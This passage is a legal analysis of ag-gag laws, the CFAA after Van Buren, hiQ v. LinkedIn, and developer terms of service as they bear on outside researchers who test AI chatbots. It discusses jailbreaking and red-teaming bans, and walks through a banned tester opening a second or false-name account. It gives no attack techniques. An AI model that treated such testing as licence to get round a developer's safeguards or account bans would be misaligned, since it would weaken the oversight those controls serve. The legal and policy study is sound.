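The Eighth Circuit reversed her in January 2024. Judge Steven Grasz wrote that the older laws dealt with a few special situations, whereas Iowa wanted to deter filming by trespassers anywhere. He reasoned that trespassers who film cause additional harm to the owner's privacy and property. He cited a 2023 decision in which another appeals court upheld Texas's restrictions on drone surveillance over private land.

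The case returned to Rose, and PETA and Iowa Citizens for Community Improvement (ICCI) continued with an as-applied challenge. ICCI's members protest in places such as bank lobbies and politicians' offices, refuse to leave, and film what happens.

In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, Inc. v. Reynolds* (2025), Judge Rose of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa ruled against both. She held that recording is protected speech even when the person filming is a trespasser, which the Eighth Circuit had only assumed. But she thought the state had shown a sufficient need for the law by pointing to two earlier incidents of trespass and recording, and to the logical link between recording and lost privacy.

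Rose also found that the groups had other ways to make their case. The law does not stop anyone from publishing a recording. ICCI could film from the sidewalk, and PETA could visit as a customer, interview willing employees or request public records. She conceded that these methods might lack the "dramatic impact" of secret footage. Her suggestions work better for a pet shop than for a pig barn, which customers do not visit. Public records are also unlikely to show how workers treat animals when no inspector is present.

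### The 2026 appeal

PETA did not appeal, but ICCI did. In April 2026, Judge Grasz ruled against ICCI in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, Inc. v. Reynolds*. He called it an open question whether the First Amendment protects a trespasser's recording at all. The Supreme Court has never held that trespassers have general free-speech rights on private property. He assumed for the sake of argument that the recordings had some protection, because he thought ICCI would lose anyway.

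The Eighth Circuit had already held in 2024 that the law was content-neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applied. Under that test, the law had to serve a substantial interest that Iowa would achieve less effectively without it. It did not have to be the least speech-restrictive option, but it could not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

ICCI did not dispute that protecting property and privacy was a substantial interest. It had needed to prove that the law affected its members before it could sue, so it had said that they stopped recording because of the penalties and would start again if the court blocked the law. Grasz treated this as evidence that the law served that interest.

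The chilling effect that allows challengers to sue therefore also helps the state win. But the evidence is narrower than Grasz suggested. ICCI's members were still willing to accept the penalties for ordinary trespass, so their statements showed that the law deterred filming, but not that it kept anyone off private property. In these cases, the law helps owners only if the filming injures them separately from the trespass.

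ICCI's main argument was that the owners had told its members to leave but had not told them to stop recording. Grasz called this "nonsensical". He reasoned that an owner who ejects a trespasser necessarily also uses the lesser power to stop her from recording there. A business also does not give up control of its property by opening it to the public for a particular purpose.

Grasz was probably right about what the owners wanted, since few people who order a protester out of a lobby would want her to stay and film. But the owners' wishes do not explain why the maximum jail term for trespassing should be more than twenty times as long with a camera as without one. Lucero's method in the Wyoming case would have required Iowa to justify that difference directly.

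The Fourth Circuit would also have asked Iowa for more evidence. In its 2023 ruling on North Carolina's law, it required the state to show with actual evidence that milder restrictions would not work, and Iowa's two earlier incidents might not have been enough. Grasz declined to follow that rule because he thought it conflicted with the version of intermediate scrutiny the Supreme Court used in 2025 to uphold the federal law on TikTok's ownership.

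Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the ruling a "definitive victory" for laws against people who lie to get onto a property and then secretly record there (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Protecting Iowa Farmers* (2026)). The ruling is less definitive for undercover employees, because the camera law applies only to trespassers, and PETA and two other groups had told the Eighth Circuit that their investigators do not commit ordinary trespass. Rose treated PETA's investigators as unlawfully present without explaining why getting a job by deception made them trespassers, and the Eighth Circuit has not decided that question. An investigator would face much greater legal risk if a manager discovered her, ordered her out and saw her stay to film.

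The Eighth Circuit also left open whether the ban on placing cameras is constitutional. Rose's 2022 ruling had blocked that ban, but the Eighth Circuit held that the groups could not challenge it because none of them said it planned to leave a camera behind. Grasz also noted that ICCI had not limited its claim to particular places or to especially important speech. A protester who filmed police using force against her might have a better case.

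### How the wording affected the result

The table compares the four laws.

| Law | Did the offense require trespass? | What the record had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2014, recording clause | No | A farm's operations | Struck down, 2018 |
| Utah 2012, recording clauses | In one clause | Images or sounds of a farm operation | Struck down, 2017 |
| Wyoming 2016, data collected after crossing private land | Yes | Information about land or its use, with a location | Struck down, 2018 |
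| Iowa 2021, use of a camera | Yes | Anything | Upheld, 2024 and 2026 |

A legislature that wants its law to survive in court would do best to copy Iowa's, which punishes only people who are already breaking another law, regardless of what they record. Wyoming's law and one clause of Utah's did not survive even though they required trespass. Unlike Iowa's law, both applied only to recording or collecting information about a particular subject.

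Comparing Iowa's law with Idaho's is an imperfect test of drafting, because Iowa also had a more sympathetic appeals court. But the Ninth Circuit, which struck down Idaho's clause, has accepted other limits on recording. In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that generally requires people to give notice before recording a conversation, even in public. That rule could obstruct an undercover investigator more than Iowa's does, because giving notice would reveal that she is recording.

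A neutral law can also restrict more people than one aimed at farms. Iowa's penalties, for example, apply to protesters in bank lobbies. Trespassers have little political support, which weakens the usual defense of neutral laws, that legislators will hesitate to burden everyone.

### Saving a chatbot's answers

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about a medicine, receives a dangerous answer, and saves and publishes it. A law against saving answers that reveal a model's faults would have the same problem as Idaho's recording clause, because officials would have to read the answer to know whether she had committed a crime. A law like Iowa's would not apply to her, because the company gave her access to the chatbot and sent her the answer.

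Even if the state replied that taking a screenshot involves none of the artistic choices McKeown described, Lucero's reasoning would still protect her, because she is preserving a fact she wants to report. The Eighth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2021, in *Ness v. City of Bloomington*, when it protected a resident who filmed in a public park to document suspected zoning violations. The developer might object under its terms of service, but that would be a contract dispute rather than a criminal prosecution.

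A researcher who uses software to collect thousands of answers is closer to the Wyoming groups. She might record the date, the exact question and the model's version, much as they recorded where they took each water sample. Collecting so many answers does not make them less useful for speech. She needs the larger collection to show how often the model fails, because a single bad answer might be a fluke.

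Her use of automated requests does give the state better reasons to regulate her. Thousands of them can burden a company's computers, and a rival copying the model would collect answers in the same way. A legal limit on the rate of automated requests, applied to every customer, would resemble the Cuba travel ban because it might slow her research but would not single out people who gather information for publication. If the legislature instead set a higher penalty for automated testing meant to expose safety failures, then under Lucero's reasoning the state would have to justify the difference.

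The researcher's position is weakest if she keeps using the service after the developer has closed her account. She then resembles an ICCI protester, since she is using a service open to the public after its owner has told her to leave. Grasz would probably say that the developer's power to exclude her includes the power to stop her from collecting answers. Her position is stronger for answers she saved before the developer closed the account, because she was still a customer when she received them.

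Two differences might help her. First, Iowa defended its law partly as a protection for privacy, but a chatbot's answers to her own questions usually reveal nothing about anyone else. This difference may not be enough in the Eighth Circuit, where Grasz gave great weight to the owner's right to exclude. Second, a developer can often block an account from its own office, whereas a farmer may not know that anyone is filming in his barn. In the Fourth Circuit, a state that wanted to jail her for saving the answers would have to show why blocking her was not enough.

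## Exceeding authorized access, on farms and on computers

A farm worker who enters a barn and a customer who logs in to a chatbot both have the owner's permission, which usually comes with rules, such as a ban on cameras or on certain kinds of questions. Two American statutes penalize people who go beyond their permission. North Carolina's Property Protection Act of 2015 lets an owner sue anyone who enters the nonpublic part of the premises and does something there that "exceeds the person's authority to enter". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. If the owner's rules decide how far permission goes, the owner can make almost anything a legal wrong by adding a rule.

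### The North Carolina act

The act grew out of a lawsuit over hidden cameras in Food Lion supermarkets, according to the Fourth Circuit's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. North Carolina Farm Bureau* (2023). In 1999 the same court predicted that North Carolina would let an employer sue a disloyal employee. Two years later the state's Supreme Court refused to recognize such a broad claim, so the legislature created one.

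The North Carolina General Statutes' *Recovery of damages for exceeding the scope of authorized access to property* allows an owner who wins to recover his losses, his legal fees and $5,000 for each day of violation. An investigator who violated the law on 30 days would owe $150,000 plus the owner's losses and fees. Anyone who directed, helped or paid her would be jointly liable.

PETA and seven other groups sued in 2016, before any employer had used the act against an investigator. PETA wanted to send someone undercover into animal-testing laboratories at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to the Associated Press' *The Supreme Court leaves in place a court victory for PETA* (2023). The groups challenged four of the act's five provisions, all except the one on organized retail theft.

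| Provision | What a person must do to be liable | A use the court did not block |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Enter as an employee without genuinely intending to work or do business there, take or "capture" documents without permission, and use them to breach the duty of loyalty | Stealing client data |
| Recording | Enter in the same way, record images or sound without permission, and use the recording to breach the duty of loyalty | Photographing documents to steal trade secrets |
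| Unattended cameras | Leave a camera or surveillance device on the employer's premises and record with it | Hiding a camera in a chief executive's office |
| Interference | Substantially interfere with the ownership or possession of land or buildings | Destroying property |

The employer's wishes matter in two ways under the first two provisions. The employer decides who may copy or film, and the employee then becomes liable if she uses the material disloyally. The act does not define loyalty or say which employees owe it.

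### Disloyalty and newsgathering

Judge Henry Floyd, writing for two of the three judges, focused on this duty of loyalty. Suppose two journalists lie to get jobs at the same plant, copy the same papers and film the same room. One keeps everything to herself, and the other publishes an article criticizing the company. Only the second would be liable, and she probably wouldn't be if her article praised the company, because praise is unlikely to breach a duty of loyalty.

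North Carolina replied that the act punished disloyalty and used speech only as evidence of it, much as a court might examine an employee's conversations to see whether he had recruited colleagues for a rival company. Floyd thought the comparison failed because publishing the critical article was itself the disloyal act. He applied strict scrutiny, which the state had already conceded the act could not pass.

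The state also argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the act was a generally applicable law, covering many kinds of conduct besides speech. Floyd answered with three imaginary rules for a public park. The first requires a license for megaphones, the second for any noise above a certain volume, and the third for dog walking, group sports or megaphones. All three restrict the person with the megaphone equally, so he thought a court should examine each under the First Amendment. The general noise rule would be the easiest to justify, because its breadth makes it a poor tool for censorship.

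The provision on unattended cameras does not mention loyalty, and Floyd's argument against it is less convincing because he read it as covering only employees, which would mean it treated an undercover worker worse than a journalist the company had invited. The text does not say who must place the camera, and the act as a whole applies to "any person".

He also found that all four provisions failed intermediate scrutiny, so his conclusion did not depend on that reading. The state had no evidence that it had tried less restrictive measures. The provisions on documents and recording were also poorly suited to their supposed purpose. An honest employee who secretly taped a colleague's private conversation would escape liability, even though the colleague would lose as much privacy as if an undercover worker had taped it. An undercover worker could be liable just for taking notes on papers left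 in a breakroom.

### What the ruling left standing

The trial judge had struck down the provisions on recording and unattended cameras entirely, reasoning that all recording is speech. Floyd reversed that part because he was unwilling to protect someone who bugs a manager's private calls or photographs papers to steal trade secrets. He also declined to follow the Ninth Circuit in treating filming itself as expressive, because PETA wanted to record news, not create art. The groups therefore won protection only for newsgathering.

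Floyd thought the same result would probably follow for "most (if not all)" people who did what PETA planned. But he explained that a federal judgment binds only the parties to the case. An employer outside the case could still sue another investigator in a North Carolina court, and the investigator would have to persuade the judge to adopt Floyd's reasoning. That is a substantial risk for a small newspaper, which could face a claim of $5,000 a day.

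Judge Rushing, who dissented, thought the Food Lion case settled the matter. In that case, the court applied no First Amendment test when it allowed an employer to sue reporters who filmed undercover. She also objected that using information is not the same as speaking. A disloyal employee might use a recording to launch a competing product, steal customers or blackmail a manager without publishing anything.

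Rushing's examples show why the court was right not to strike down the provisions completely. They are a weaker justification for applying the provisions to PETA, which planned to publish its recordings. She was more persuasive about the ban on interfering with property. Floyd worried that it could cover a worker whose report of safety violations led officials to close a plant. Rushing called such examples "outlandish", and no state court had read the provision that way.

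The North Carolina Farm Bureau Federation, the state's largest farm group, asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that the ruling gave activists a license to break the law in the name of newsgathering and threatened many ordinary claims by property owners. The state filed its own petition. The justices considered the case at three consecutive conferences and refused to hear it in October 2023 without giving reasons, according to *Court will not hear PETA undercover recording case* (Howe, 2023). Their refusal left the ruling in force but did not endorse it.

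### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

The Supreme Court had dealt with the similar phrase in the CFAA two years earlier. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, was allowed to search a license-plate database for law enforcement purposes, but he searched it in exchange for money. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by breaking his department's rule.

The case depended on the meaning of the word "so". Under the statute, a person exceeds authorized access by using a computer to obtain information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would have included the department's rule about purposes. Van Buren read it to mean "by using that computer". On his reading, he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to get license-plate records from the database.

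The Court agreed with Van Buren in June 2021, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the government's reading would extend the law to breaches of any written limit, even one in a private agreement. She called the correct test "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area inside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) illustrates this with two folders. Someone allowed to open Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but may violate it by opening Folder X, which is off limits to him.

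Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, reasoning much as Judge Bea and the Eighth Circuit did about farms. He wrote that a person who has permission to enter land for one purpose but enters for another is a trespasser, and that the same should be true of a computer. Barrett's majority also treated the CFAA as a law against trespass, but held that it punishes people for where they go on a computer, whatever their reasons.

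In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technology can close a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. If an employer forbids staff to open the games folder on their computers but does not lock it, an employee who plays solitaire might be entering a closed area. The Congressional Research Service raises this possibility but notes that much of the opinion suggests otherwise. EFF, a digital-rights group, also doubts that clever drafting can easily turn a breach of contract into a crime.

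Another footnote links authorization to authentication, in which a computer checks a user's password or other credentials. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a test based on technology, thinks authentication is probably the right dividing line (*The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, 2021). He distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps" that slow a visitor down without making her a trespasser.

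An outside tester therefore does not commit a federal crime just by questioning a chatbot to study its weaknesses, even if the company's terms forbid customers to do so. Such a term limits her purpose, much as the police department's rule limited Van Buren's. Using a stolen password to reach a model the company had not released would be different, because she would have no authorization to access it.

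The ruling also means that an employee whose job gives her access to internal safety reports does not violate the CFAA by opening them for a journalist, though she may violate trade-secret law or her contract. The documents provision of North Carolina's act would not apply to her either, provided she had taken the job in good faith. It would apply to an undercover reporter in the same job, who would need Floyd's ruling to protect her.

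Floyd and Barrett limited owners' power in different ways. Floyd's ruling protects people based on what they are doing, so it helps a journalist but not a thief of trade secrets. Barrett's ruling applies regardless of motive. It helped a corrupt police officer, but it does not protect well-meaning people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Barrett was also interpreting a statute, which Congress could amend. If Congress made it a crime to break a website's terms, researchers would need the First Amendment to protect them.

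### Fake accounts and job discrimination

A group of academics had already sought a ruling on that constitutional question in *Sandvig v. Barr*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. To find out whether employment websites discriminated by race and gender, they planned to give the sites false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. Before starting, they sued the Justice Department, arguing that the threat of prosecution under the CFAA violated their right to free speech.

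Judge John Bates ruled in March 2020 that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA. MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020) quotes his two main concerns: that such terms do not give people adequate notice of what they could be imprisoned for, and that enforcing them through criminal law would give private companies a power that belongs to legislators, and each website could become "its own criminal jurisdiction".

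*Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Bates dismissed the case as moot, without deciding the First Amendment question, because the planned research was not a crime. The researchers still got the assurance they needed, but it was limited because a trial court's decision does not bind other judges, the websites could still sue for breach of contract, and no site had told these researchers to stay away.

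### *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

The data company hiQ did receive such a warning. It used software to collect public profiles from LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and sold employers predictions about which workers might leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn, which was developing a similar product, sent a letter ordering hiQ to stop and threatening to use the CFAA. A LinkedIn manager had written that she was "a big fan" of making her job easier by "knocking out the competition".

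hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that made LinkedIn let it back in. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider the case, and hiQ won again in the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). The court doubted that access could be "without authorization" when a site is generally open to everyone but refuses one visitor. On this view, public profiles have no gate for LinkedIn to close. But the court was deciding only whether to keep the temporary order, so it held that hiQ had raised "serious questions" and did not finally settle what the CFAA means.

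LinkedIn did better with its contract claim. Its user agreement prohibited automated collection and fake identities, and hiQ had accepted the agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the trial judge in the Northern District of California found that hiQ had broken both rules.

However, he did not give LinkedIn final judgment on the automated collection, because a jury might have decided that LinkedIn had given up its right to complain. There was evidence that LinkedIn had known about the collection since 2014, and its employees had attended and spoken at hiQ's conferences. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if it sued over how a tester got her published results after its staff had praised them for years.

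The fake accounts were different because LinkedIn had not known about them. hiQ had hired contractors to check profiles by hand while logged in, and advised them to use fake accounts in case LinkedIn banned them. The judge held hiQ responsible for this breach without requiring proof of harm to LinkedIn, since a court can award nominal damages for a broken contract.

The parties settled in December 2022. Their *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) included a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, a permanent ban on collecting LinkedIn's data, and the destruction of hiQ's code and the data it had gathered. An order to destroy her data could hurt a researcher more than a money judgment would, because she would lose the evidence behind her findings.

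In its settlement with LinkedIn, hiQ accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, partly because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Lawyers nonetheless often describe hiQ as winning on the CFAA and losing on contract. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that hiQ's concession is not a precedent. By then hiQ had no active business and little reason to keep fighting. The Ninth Circuit's ruling still helps people who collect information from open pages, but it is much less help to anyone who needs an account.

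### Federal policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Under the same policy, prosecutors should not treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime in itself.

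This protection has gaps for people who test AI. A tester who finds that a chatbot reveals other customers' messages has clearly found a security flaw, but one who finds that it gives worse medical advice to women probably has not. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay researchers for reporting flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne has since offered companies a voluntary safe harbor for such work.

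Even where the policy applies, it guides only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. Companies can still sue under the CFAA if they can show, for example, a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. The policy treats access as unauthorized once the owner has clearly withdrawn permission, such as in a written demand that the person received and understood. A researcher who continues after such a demand would have to rely on the exception for good-faith security research.

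### The copyright exemption that failed

Copyright law adds another possible risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress considers temporary exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers sought one for studying the trustworthiness of generative AI, including bias and harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protection for such research.

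The Librarian refused on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register accepted that the research was important but was not persuaded that section 1201 was the obstacle. Researchers had complained mostly that companies suspended accounts and imposed restrictive terms, which an exemption would not prevent. She suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

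The refusal did not make AI research illegal, and the Register's reasoning offers testers some help. If the real obstacle is a company's power over its accounts, asking a chatbot difficult questions may not involve section 1201. But the researchers did not get the certainty they wanted. Their next chance for an exemption comes in the round due to end in 2027.

### State and British computer-crime laws

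*Van Buren* interpreted only the federal statute, and states can define unauthorized access more broadly. California's computer-crime law punishes certain uses of data "without permission", and hiQ accepted possible liability under it as well. The North Carolina General Statutes' *Damages for computer trespass* (2019) lets victims sue for their losses, including lost profits. The related criminal law can apply to someone who has permission to use a computer but exceeds that permission, if she also intends one of several listed results, such as copying data without authorization. A developer could argue that its terms set the limits of permission, which is close to the argument the Supreme Court rejected under the CFAA.

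Washington State has gone further than the federal government in protecting researchers. Its computer-crime law excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access without authorization, and it does not treat a breach of a website's terms as access without permission. These limits are in a statute, so a new attorney general could not withdraw them. But the research exclusion, like the federal policy, is about security and may not cover a study of bias.

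In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. As Parliament passed it, the act had no defense for good-faith research, so a tester's intention to protect the public would not affect her guilt, only a prosecutor's decision or a judge's sentence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities under certain safeguards.

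### A banned tester opens a second account

Suppose a researcher pays for a chatbot account in her own name and asks questions to test the chatbot's safeguards. Her legal position changes when the company notices, closes her account and tells her by email that she may no longer use the service. It changes again when she opens a second account and continues.

Her original testing was lawful under the CFAA. The company had given her an account, and she used it to get answers that any customer could get. If its terms prohibited the testing, she may have broken her contract, but *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* weigh against a criminal charge.

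The CFAA also leaves her free to study the answers she has already saved, ask the company to reverse the ban, or test a different company's model. If the developer has published a model's weights, she can run that model on her own computer without entering the company's systems. The license may restrict how she uses it, but that restriction would again be a matter of contract.

The second account is harder to judge. If she uses her real name, tells the company about the ban and receives its approval, she has permission again. If she uses her real name but the automated sign-up system fails to recognize her, she could argue that the company checked her details and let her in. She could also point to the authentication test Kerr favors, since the company issued her a valid password and she did not steal or guess one. The company would answer that it had banned her personally, and that an error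 by its sign-up system did not lift the ban.

In the Ninth Circuit, the company would have the better argument. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but continuing to use the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can. Facebook had told Power Ventures by letter to stop and had tried to block its connection. In hiQ, the court distinguished that case because Facebook's pages required a password, while the LinkedIn profiles were public. A chatbot that requires customers to log in is more like Facebook. If anyone can use it without an account, the researcher could rely more on hiQ.

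The form of the ban matters too. If an automatic suspension gives only "unusual activity" as the reason, she might not know whether the company objects to her or to something her software did. A letter that names her and forbids all further use would weaken any claim that she thought she still had permission. Under its policy, the Justice Department would also treat her as unauthorized from then on.

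Opening the second account under a false name is even riskier. If the terms forbid false identities, she has almost certainly broken them. As with hiQ's contractors, the company would not need to prove any loss to win a contract case. Asking a colleague to log in for her would not solve the problem, because the court in *Power Ventures* also warned against using a third party to get around a ban. A colleague who independently decides to run her own study from her own account is much safer.

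Finally, the researcher might argue that Floyd's ruling protects her because she is gathering news. That argument would be strong if a state punished her only for publishing criticism, but it is weaker against a law that forbids anyone banned from a computer system to enter it, whatever they intend to publish. Floyd accepted that journalists must obey laws against breaking and entering. To benefit from his ruling, she would first have to persuade a court that opening a second account is more like bringing a notebook to a place where she was allowed to be than like breaking in.

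## Terms of service that forbid testing

When a developer closes a researcher's account, it usually relies on its terms of service, which are spread over several documents. Customers accept a general contract and a usage policy that lists forbidden activities, and breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Customers who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) accept a separate business contract.

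### What five developers forbid

OpenAI has the bluntest wording. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. The company does not define safety testing, and read literally, the ban covers a parent who asks a chatbot about drugs to see what it would tell a teenager. Yet the same document allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its other limits, so a researcher who measures how often a model gets medical questions wrong could describe her work as either forbidden or allowed.

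OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners", each limited to an approved use under approved conditions. Its only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A researcher who obtained an exception would no longer be an outside tester.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking a model (wording requests so that it ignores its safeguards) without the company's prior authorization. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic also asks customers to report harmful or biased answers they come across, but they need its permission before jailbreaking a model to look for faults. Banned customers may not return through another account, and nobody else may give them access.

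Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a vaguer ban on conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including "reputational harms". An accurate report that its AI gives dangerous answers could expose the company to such harm.

Google's general terms, as revised in May 2024, forbid jailbreaking outside its safety and bug-testing programs. Its separate policy on generative AI allows exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but Google decides when to make them. Meta's 2024 policy for its downloadable Llama 3.2 models forbids intentionally circumventing safety measures.

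xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. For consumers, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) leave the list of forbidden conduct to a separate acceptable-use policy. They do not apply to people who use Grok on the social network X, which has its own terms. X's 2026 terms count jailbreaking as misuse, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

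Developers are more tolerant of benchmarking, which means scoring a product on a standard set of tasks, than of jailbreaking. An earlier business version of xAI's *Terms of Service* barred tools used to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". The general restrictions in the October 2026 enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) omit that wording. Lawyers call bans on benchmarking DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database software look slow. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent.

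The developers also restrict how customers collect and use answers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the consumer version of ChatGPT, forbid customers from extracting answers automatically. The table lists the main rules; the entries for Google and Meta come from their 2024 terms.

| Developer | Automated collection | Training other models on the answers | Ending access |
|---|---|---|---|
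| OpenAI | Forbids it in consumer products | Forbids it for models meant to replace its own | After a breach, to obey the law, or if the use could cause harm |
| Anthropic | Consumers need an API key or explicit permission | Requires authorization | At any time, without notice |
| Google | Forbids it where a page's machine-readable instructions do | Forbids it | After a serious or repeated breach, or harmful conduct |
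| Meta (Llama 3.2) | Sets no limit on a downloaded copy | Allows it if a model released to others has a name beginning with "Llama" | May end the license after a breach |
| SpaceXSI | Leaves this to its acceptable-use policy | Business customers need permission in their order form | For any reason or none, where the law permits |

A tester who needs thousands of answers can usually get them by paying for an API. But the API may not give the same answers as the consumer app, where the developer can add instructions and filters. If she wants to know what ordinary users see, she may have to type her questions into the app by hand.

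The rules on training are aimed at rivals, but they can also apply to researchers. OpenAI's ban covers people who only supply training material, and it applies even to answers first collected for an evaluation. If a researcher publishes 10,000 faulty answers so that others can check her work, and a competitor trains a model on them, OpenAI could argue that she supplied the material, although the rule's natural target is someone who meant to help the competitor. Anthropic's business terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also forbid helping others to build a competing product. That could worry a university laboratory that both tests commercial models and trains its own.

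### How the policies have changed since 2024

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. All seven companies published a usage policy, but only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced theirs. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

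OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised not to pursue people who did security research in good faith. Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so the promise gave little protection to anyone they disliked. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere, the most permissive of the seven, allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported the harmful answers immediately and used them only to document the results responsibly.

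Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Repeated suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and opening a new account is hard when the company has blocked her credit card and email address. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or what led to them. They were also campaigning for a change in policy. They acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, and that their sample left out people who never started testing because the terms deterred them.

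Procedures have improved since then. Anthropic and SpaceXSI now offer appeals, and Anthropic has its verification programs. But the bans have become more explicit. In 2024 the main complaint was that developers praised outside research without explaining when they allowed it. OpenAI's current policy more clearly forbids unsolicited safety testing, and it does not mention the earlier promise to academic researchers.

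### Why a win against an ag-gag law does not void a contract

The courts' objections to Idaho's recording ban might not apply to a developer's ban on testing, first because the First Amendment restricts only state action. A private company's decisions are not state action, however large the company is. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that hosting so much public debate required YouTube to respect the First Amendment.

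The next premise is that terms of service are private promises the customer made in exchange for access. If the developer only closes her account, no government official is involved.

A lawsuit is different because the developer needs a judge to order the researcher to pay or to stop. The developer must therefore also argue that courts may enforce such promises without violating the First Amendment. That argument relies on the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Cohen v. Cowles Media*.

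Dan Cohen worked on a Republican campaign in Minnesota's 1982 election for governor. He gave court records to reporters who promised not to name him. The records showed that the other party's candidate for lieutenant governor had an old conviction for petty theft. Editors at two newspapers published Cohen's name because they decided voters should know who had supplied the records. Cohen lost his job the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation and also punitive damages, which an appeals court later removed.

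The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not forbid compensation for the broken promise. Justice Byron White reasoned that Minnesota's law required everyone to keep certain promises and did not single out the press. The newspapers had restricted their own speech by making the promise. Minnesota's highest court then restored the $200,000.

White accepted that a court's enforcement of a promise is state action. The Constitution therefore bears on a developer's lawsuit to enforce its terms, though not on its decision to close an account. The developer still wins the lawsuit because contract law is generally applicable. The farm rulings leave contracts alone for the same reason. Judge Floyd limited a North Carolina statute that penalized disloyal newsgathering, but he did not excuse reporters from ordinary contracts.

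*Cohen* fits AI testing less well than this summary suggests. The reporters made a specific promise to one man in exchange for his documents, whereas a ban on safety testing is written by the company and can keep an entire subject from being investigated. Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, would have weighed the information's value to the public. Under his approach, a tester who had found a chatbot recommending lethal doses of a drug would have a strong defense. White's majority opinion did not weigh that value, and it is still the law.

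### Terms that customers cannot negotiate

A customer cannot bargain with OpenAI over its usage policy and has probably not read it. American courts still enforce standard online contracts if the customer had fair notice and did something to show agreement, such as clicking a button. They can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but a term is not unconscionable just because the contract was take-it-or-leave-it. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, the term itself must also be unfairly harsh. A ban on jailbreaking would probably not be unconscionable, because most customers lose little by it.

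Consumer law in some countries can limit the terms a company may impose. SpaceXSI reserves the right to cut off consumers for no reason where the law permits, but its European terms require a "reasonable and valid basis" for doing so.

Judges can also refuse to enforce a promise if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In the closest precedent, New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, over a clause that prohibited customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without the company's consent. In 2003 a state trial judge ordered the company to stop using the clause, mainly because its wording misled customers into thinking that the law itself imposed the restriction. The judge might have allowed a ban that was clearly presented as the company's own rule.

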